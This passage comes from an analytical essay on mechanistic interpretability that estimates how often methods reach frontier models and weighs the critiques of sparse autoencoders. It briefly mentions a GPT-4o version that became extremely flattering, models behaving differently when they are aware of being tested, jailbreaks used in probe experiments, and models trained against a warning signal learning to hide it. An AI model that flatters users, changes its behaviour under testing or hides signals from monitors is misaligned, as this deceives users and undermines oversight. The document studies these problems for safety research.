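Even if the methods were independent, the range would be wide. The usual 95% limits use Greenwood's formula:

S(t) ± 1.96 × S(t) × √(sum of d / (n × (n − d)))

The sum has one term for each arrival up to t. For five years it has five terms, from 1/(14 × 13) to 1/(6 × 5), and comes to 0.067, which has a square root of 0.258. The limits are therefore 0.58 ± 0.29, so after five years between 29% and 88% of methods have not arrived and between 12% and 71% have. For three years, the estimate is that 30% have arrived, with a range of 5% to 55%.

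These ranges are probably too narrow. According to *Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function*, Greenwood's formula understates the uncertainty in small samples, and heavy censoring also makes the estimate less reliable. Half of the cases here are censored.

*Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* describes an alternative from the statistician Richard Peto, which calculates the size of a fully observed sample that would be equally informative. It divides the number of cases still waiting by the estimated share still waiting. At five years that is 3/0.58, or about 5.2, so the table gives about as much information on five-year arrivals as five methods followed for the full five years. Wilson's method, a standard interval for small samples, then gives a range of 13% to 78% for the share that arrive within five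 years.

The median is even less certain. The lower limit for the share still waiting is already below one half at 24 months (45%), so the true median could be as short as 24 months. The upper limit is still above one half at 77 months (72%), so the data provide no useful upper limit for the median.

Choosing a narrower group of similar methods doesn't remove the problem. Take the methods meant to explain a model's computation across many inputs, which could include all seven non-arrivals. None has arrived, and five have been under observation for at least 30 months. For a case with no events, the antimalarial paper gives an upper limit of

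1 − 0.025^(1/N)

where N is the effective sample size. With N = 5 the limit is 52%, so even a record of no arrivals allows for about half of such methods arriving within 30 months. The group is also suspect because its definition comes after the outcomes. Someone who counted attribution graphs as an explanation of this kind would have an arrival in it.

### Using the result in a forecast

The share of methods that reach a frontier model by a fixed time is more useful than the median delay, which ranges from 38 to 107 months, or cannot be estimated, depending on reasonable analysis choices. Someone planning around a newly published method could start from a 30% chance that it reaches a frontier model within three years and a 42% chance within five. Counting only the seven methods that succeeded would give 57% (four of seven) and 71% (five of seven). The uncertainty range for the five-year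 estimate extends to about 71%, so the sample is too small to rule out the higher figure statistically.

For a method that has already waited, the forecaster divides one point on the curve by another. Parameter decomposition is 23 months old, when the curve stands at 79%. A year later it stands at 70%, so the chance of an arrival in the next 12 months is

1 − 0.70/0.79 = 11%

The earlier formula, which assumed that half of all methods eventually arrive, gave 9 to 11%. The new figure agrees partly by luck, because it depends entirely on steering vectors having arrived at 24 months. By the same calculation, parameter decomposition has a 26% chance of arriving before it is five years old.

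These are the chances of a first recorded use at any level, mostly by a company studying its own model. They are too high for an outside group without access to such a model, and for a plan that needs a method reliable enough to justify delaying a release.

If all seven methods that hadn't reached a frontier model did so on 6 December 2026, the day after the count, the median of the 14 lags would be 30.5 months. Later arrivals could only leave that median unchanged or raise it. With these dates, the median for the whole group is therefore longer than the 24 months estimated from the successes alone, whichever estimator is used.

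## Separating conceptual from engineering obstacles

The estimate that 42% of methods reach frontier models within five years doesn't account for why the rest don't, which matters for a forecast. Computing power gets cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so a forecaster can work out roughly when a method held back only by cost will become affordable, but can't use a similar trend to predict when someone will have the new idea that another method needs.

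An obstacle that requires a new idea can still be overcome. Influence functions gave poor estimates of their intended quantity in deep networks, but five years after the method was first used there, researchers worked out that the estimates were accurate for a different quantity. This obstacle was conceptual because more computing power would not have led them to that finding.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell the two kinds of obstacle apart:

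1. Would a thousandfold increase in computing power remove the obstacle?
2. Does the failure already show in small models?
3. Did a cheaper version keep the property that made the method worth having?
4. Did the method's successors meet its original requirement or drop it?

A thousandfold increase in computing power would be enough for most methods whose computation grows in proportion to a model's size. Running ACDC on one prompt in Chinchilla, for example, would take about ten days at the speed it reached on GPT-2 Large. Hardware a thousand times as fast would cut that to about 15 minutes. But some methods need computation that multiplies with every added layer or token. In a model with 12 heads per layer, each additional layer multiplies the number of paths in a path expansion by 13, so a thousandfold increase would allow fewer than three more layers. Proving a language model's accuracy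 by running every possible input scales even worse, because with a vocabulary of 50,000, each additional input token multiplies the computation by 50,000.

Developers have to use the extra computing power for the method alone. If they also use it to train larger models, a weight-sparse transformer will still need far more computing power than an ordinary model of similar ability.

When a method fails on a small model, the model's size can't be the reason. Success on a small model is less informative, because new conceptual problems may appear in larger ones.

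Versions of a method that need less compute show whether compute was the real difficulty. The approximation that made influence functions fast enough to use was about as accurate as the slow calculation. Edge attribution patching is far faster than ACDC, but a refined version of it found much less accurate circuits in the Pythia models.

The evidence from successors is only suggestive. Developers may drop a requirement because they can't meet it, or because they no longer think it necessary.

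### The seven non-arrivals classified

| Method | Would 1,000 times the computing power be enough? | Fails in small models? | Did a cheaper version keep the key property? | Did successors meet the requirement? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | no | yes | no | no | Conceptual: false explanations can pass even for a sum of four numbers, and nobody has a detailed enough hypothesis about a frontier model to test. |
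| ACDC | for speed, yes | yes | partly | partly | Mixed: its slowness is an engineering problem, but it misses redundant parts in a toy model and finds different circuits for one behaviour. |
| Parameter decomposition | unknown | partly | no | VPD tightened it, ASPD dropped part of it | Undecided: its developers keep fixing faults, but a strong adversary still breaks the decomposition of a 67-million-weight model. |
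| Path expansion | no | yes | partly | no | Conceptual: the sum over paths stops at the first MLP block, and attribution graphs continue only by replacing that block with something else. |
| Local Interaction Basis | no | yes | none known | they dropped its main assumption | Conceptual: it can't find more directions than a layer has dimensions, however long it runs. |
| Compact proofs | no | yes | no | not beyond small models | Conceptual: errors that cancel in practice add up in the proof unless someone can explain why they cancel. |
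| Weight-sparse transformers | for cost, perhaps | no | too early to say | not beyond small models | Mostly engineering: the method works at small sizes for a very high price, but nobody knows whether larger sparse models would stay interpretable. |

The version of causal scrubbing that takes less compute replaces everything outside a circuit with its average value. Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that this is a weaker test.

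Parameter decomposition is the hardest method to classify. Even if the compute it needs grew only in proportion to the number of weights, a thousandfold increase in compute would take VPD from 67 million weights to 67 billion, still far short of a trillion. The adversary may have succeeded on the small model because training was imperfect, which is fixable, or because the network doesn't divide into separate mechanisms, a conceptual obstacle that can't be fixed.

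No method in the table was held back by cost alone. This is partly a selection effect, because when cost is the only obstacle, a company can pay it, and the method then reaches frontier models and is excluded from the table. Methods that never reached frontier models are therefore more likely than methods in general to have conceptual problems.

Several of the methods also depend on the same unanswered question of what the natural parts of a network are. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many of the groups involved, acknowledges that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature. It describes finding the correct way to divide networks as a central open problem.

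### What a stall proves by itself

It is tempting to skip the tests and infer a conceptual obstacle from the stall. The full argument would be:

1. Several companies have enough computing power, staff and access to remove any engineering obstacle.
2. At least one of them wanted the method to work on its frontier model.
3. A company that wants a method and faces only engineering obstacles will remove them within a few years.
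4. Nobody has made the method work on a frontier model.
5. Therefore the obstacle is conceptual.

The published record supports the claim that nobody has made these methods work. It contains little evidence about whether any company tried or wanted to, and a method might also stall for other reasons.

Lack of access to frontier weights only partly explains why these methods never reached frontier models. Anthropic developed path expansion, OpenAI developed weight-sparse transformers, and ACDC's lead author, Arthur Conmy, later worked at Google DeepMind. Outsiders could also have gone beyond GPT-2 Small without a closed model, since open models with billions of weights have been available for years. Researchers have run ACDC's successors on some of these models, but nobody seems to have tried causal scrubbing on one.

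Research groups sometimes change direction because of the obstacle, so the change is not always a separate explanation for why a method never reached frontier models. Redwood Research left interpretability partly because its explanations scored poorly. Apollo Research's change of focus is a better example of a separate cause, but the parameter decomposition team continued its work at Goodfire.

SAEs probably drew people away from other methods. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind speculated that the field had somewhat overinvested in them. If a lack of researchers' attention had been the main obstacle, other methods should have recovered once enthusiasm for SAEs faded. Parameter decomposition has grown since then, but causal scrubbing and ACDC have not reached larger models. The comparison is rough because much of the effort shifted from SAEs to more practical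 work rather than to other ways of explaining whole networks.

Lack of demand is the most serious rival explanation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how each added layer of complexity brings more settings, code and bugs, and warns that "if your thing is too complicated, no one will use it." Gao describes a related problem with incentives. Few people want to write papers that apply a stricter test to a circuit, because they may work much harder for a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Both problems are engineering obstacles by the definition used here, because money and staff could overcome them.

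A method's failure to reach frontier models is, by itself, weak evidence of a conceptual obstacle. The case against causal scrubbing, path expansion, the Local Interaction Basis and compact proofs rests on specific problems that researchers found in small models, and it would be just as strong if the methods were new. Lack of demand is enough to explain why nobody has run ACDC on a frontier model.

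### Sparse autoencoders after they arrived

Reaching a frontier model may not prove that a method's concepts are sound, if stalling earlier doesn't prove the opposite. SAEs are a good test case because researchers examined them closely after they reached Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks (text added to get past a model's safety training). They chose this task because people outside interpretability would care about it. They expected a probe using only a few SAE features to rely on the relevant concepts and ignore accidental patterns in the training data. If so, it should work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activations.

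They tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with about nine billion weights. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and evaluated them on 3,850 from other datasets, with different jailbreaks. Some of the new prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to put a harmful question into capital letters without answering it.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on new ones, where the score is the chance that a random harmful prompt gets a higher rating than a random harmless one. Probes that used a single SAE feature did worse. With five or more features the gap mostly closed, but these probes were near perfect on familiar prompts and worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

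The SAEs had lost some of the relevant information. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the original activations, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. Further SAE training on chat conversations reduced the drop on new prompts only to 0.039.

SAEs did help in another way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which worked only because the harmless dataset alone contained questions. The team removed this and similar accidental patterns before comparing the probes. This made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, since the linear probe might otherwise have learned them too.

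The team gave SAEs lower priority, citing its own disappointing results and those of others. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), one of the papers it cited, by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, tested SAE probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifts between training and test data. According to Smith and colleagues, sparse probes rarely performed best, and did so mainly when many labels were wrong or perhaps when data were scarce. Anthropic researchers found that SAEs were slightly better at detecting biological misuse.

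Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, replied that the experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs divide activations correctly. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not give probes that work better on new prompts. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and decide which ones the classifier may use.

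Marks's example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and wrongly relies on gender. A person can remove the SAE features related to gender without labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Marks conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on this task, so the example is weaker evidence for SAEs than it first seemed.

Marks is right about the logic, and Smith and colleagues admitted that they were no longer sure an ideal SAE should beat a probe. But the size of the gap between the two still matters. A simple probe found the information in the activations, while no SAE feature captured it equally well. Anyone relying on SAE features to list a model's dangerous concepts should expect some to be missing.

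### Comparison with random features

Another test of SAEs is how well they do when part of them is random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first created artificial activations so that they would know the true features. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers built from about 20 active features, out of a possible 3,200. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

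When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features, and one of them found only 3. The fourth, TopK, which allows only a fixed number of active features on each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as they are in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them common features. This is worrying for safety work because signs of deception or sabotage are presumably rare.

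On real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. The first fixed each feature's direction at a random value. The second instead fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature, also at random values. The third let directions change, but kept their similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or higher, where 1 means identical.

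This last version did about as well as the fully trained SAEs. It accounted for 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the trained SAEs. Its features scored 0.88 on an automated test of how easy they were to explain, compared with 0.90. It sometimes scored higher than the trained SAEs on a test of whether changing a feature could alter one fact without disturbing others, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while leaving its language as French.

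But a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach 0.6 with any unrelated direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. So this version could have learned a great deal about the model's real features, and its good scores don't show that random features are enough.

The versions with truly fixed parts are a better baseline, and they did worse than the fully trained SAE on most measures. They accounted for only 58 to 60% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.63 on the editing test, where the fully trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. On classification with a single feature, however, the SAE with fixed random directions matched the fully trained one at 0.70. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will often fit a concept by luck, so a high score on that test can't show that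 an SAE has found the model's own concepts. The reconstruction and editing tests are still somewhat informative.

Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs as an approach. They did not test transcoders or crosscoders.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026), by Thomas Heap and colleagues, raises a similar problem. They trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs scored similarly on reconstruction and ease of explanation to SAEs for trained models.

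Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of the developers of causal scrubbing, reads Heap and colleagues' result more hopefully. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, he suggests that it mainly shows the weakness of automated explanations, which should improve as language models get better at writing them. He calls the turn against SAEs an overcorrection, although he says they did not help in his own research. His explanation may account for some of the automated scores, but not for the features that SAEs missed in the artificial data, because no language model judged that result.

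### The same tests applied to SAEs

SAEs would not have done well on the four tests. More computing power allows larger dictionaries and smaller errors, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that enlarging the dictionary ends with a separate feature for every example, which explains nothing. The failures also appear in small models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that replacing GPT-2 Small's activations with SAE reconstructions lowered its performance by 10% when the SAEs were trained on task data, and by 40% when they were trained on general text.

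The successors to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) haven't removed the problem either. Google DeepMind says transcoders and crosscoders have similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs, and reports that SAEs' errors show no sign of disappearing.

SAEs therefore reached frontier models with conceptual problems much like those of methods that did not. A method's use on frontier models shows that it is feasible to run at that scale and that someone found its output useful, but not that it describes the network correctly. Other methods, such as steering vectors, depend less on a correct description because they can succeed without a theory of what the network's true parts are.

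### Whether scaling favours weaker standards

SAEs may have reached frontier models because so few results would count as failure. Training an SAE on any model produces a dictionary of features, some of which will look meaningful. A compact proof for a large model would also produce a result, but everyone could see that the guarantee was worthless. If developers publish whatever looks successful, methods judged by easier standards will reach frontier models first.

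Gao partly supports this idea. He writes that the strongest measures researchers can think of give "a score of precisely zero" for every existing method, so they have to use weaker ones. He describes Anthropic's circuit tracing, which produces attribution graphs, as giving up some rigour to reach frontier models. ASPD also reached larger models partly by dropping two of VPD's requirements.

Probes don't fit this pattern. They must classify new examples correctly, which is a strict standard, yet they have reached frontier models. Steering vectors also face a testable standard, since they must change a model's behaviour in a way that others can measure. Like SAEs, both methods can be useful without explaining the whole computation. Scaling seems to favour methods that make limited claims, whether those claims are easy or hard to check.

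The distinction between conceptual and engineering obstacles matters when forecasting a new method from those that reached frontier models. A new kind of probe resembles those methods, but a method for proving that a model contains no mechanism for deception does not, even if both papers appear in the same year and use the same small model.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether methods that aim at full explanations are still worth pursuing. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Under this approach, a team picks a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

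The Google DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's work on suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Despite all the effort that had gone into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the team thinks the best method in that work was a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want.

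The team gives several kinds of reasons for thinking complete reverse engineering is far out of reach. Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough for frontier use, which is at least partly an engineering problem. Networks also repair themselves when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Backup heads cause this problem even in GPT-2 Small, so more computing power is unlikely to solve it. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so an explanation of a single prediction covers less of what they do.

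Google DeepMind does not rule out that full reverse engineering could succeed with more time, and still regards it as one of several reasonable bets. But it wants work that produces useful results within about ten years, and preferably within two to five. Someone willing to wait longer could accept all of its evidence and still choose differently.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's critique

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend assuming that the mechanistic approach will not work. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following individual molecules. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind may be less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would have to compress the model at least a billionfold, and they expect that to lose the rare cases, which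 are often the dangerous ones.

They also list methods that excited people and then disappointed them. One is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a model's decision. The maps barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values, and some SAE scores today barely change in the same test. Another is the circuit study of Chinchilla, which took months and gave only a partial explanation.

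Their argument about compression is strong against a short explanation of an entire model, but weaker against one of a single behaviour, which may involve only a small part of the network. For example, a nine-connection circuit completely explains how a sparse model closes quotation marks, though researchers trained that model to have simple circuits.

As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control the model. Four months later, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a method much closer to this than to circuit analysis. That work supports their advice about what to study, though it also counts against their claim that interpretability has produced almost nothing.

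### Potts's defence

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) answers the view that networks are too complex to understand by comparing AI with biology. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. He also lists cases in which interpretability improved models, such as new architectures that drew on the discovery of induction heads.

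The comparison with biology is encouraging, but it doesn't show that complete explanations are possible. Biologists can cure diseases without fully understanding how a cell works, which is closer to Nanda's approach than to full reverse engineering.

Potts largely agrees with the critics about safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or any other analysis of the model's internals. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no safety success story. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the next month, is probably the best candidate since then.

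If Potts's livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for later, when he expects such tests to start failing.

### Researchers who still aim for full understanding

Gao thinks people are wrong to declare ambitious interpretability dead. He compares understanding a network to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output. He also thinks a safety technique is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works now.

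He hopes to produce a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and use what researchers learn from it to build an interpretable GPT-2. Methods that could never scale might then help researchers design ones that do. If he is right, counting only the methods that reach frontier models undervalues weight-sparse transformers, because their main benefit could come through a different method.

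A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* questioned whether its goal is coherent, arguing that no person can hold all the details of a large model in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network, so a person would still need all those details. The commenter asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic interpretability if researchers settle for a robust but incomplete answer.

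Another commenter defended the ambitious approach, arguing that simpler methods work only for a limited time. If developers train a model against a warning signal, the model may learn to hide the signal without changing the behaviour. A deeper explanation could help developers find and correct the cause of the behaviour. The commenter thought ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, might be enough.

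The two sides would judge some results differently even if they agreed on the facts. Suppose someone explains a model the size of GPT-2 Small well enough to pass full causal scrubbing, but the explanation doesn't help with any practical task. Gao would consider this a major advance. Google DeepMind says that ambitious work, like all other work, should have to be validated on tasks, so by its standard the result would not yet count for much.
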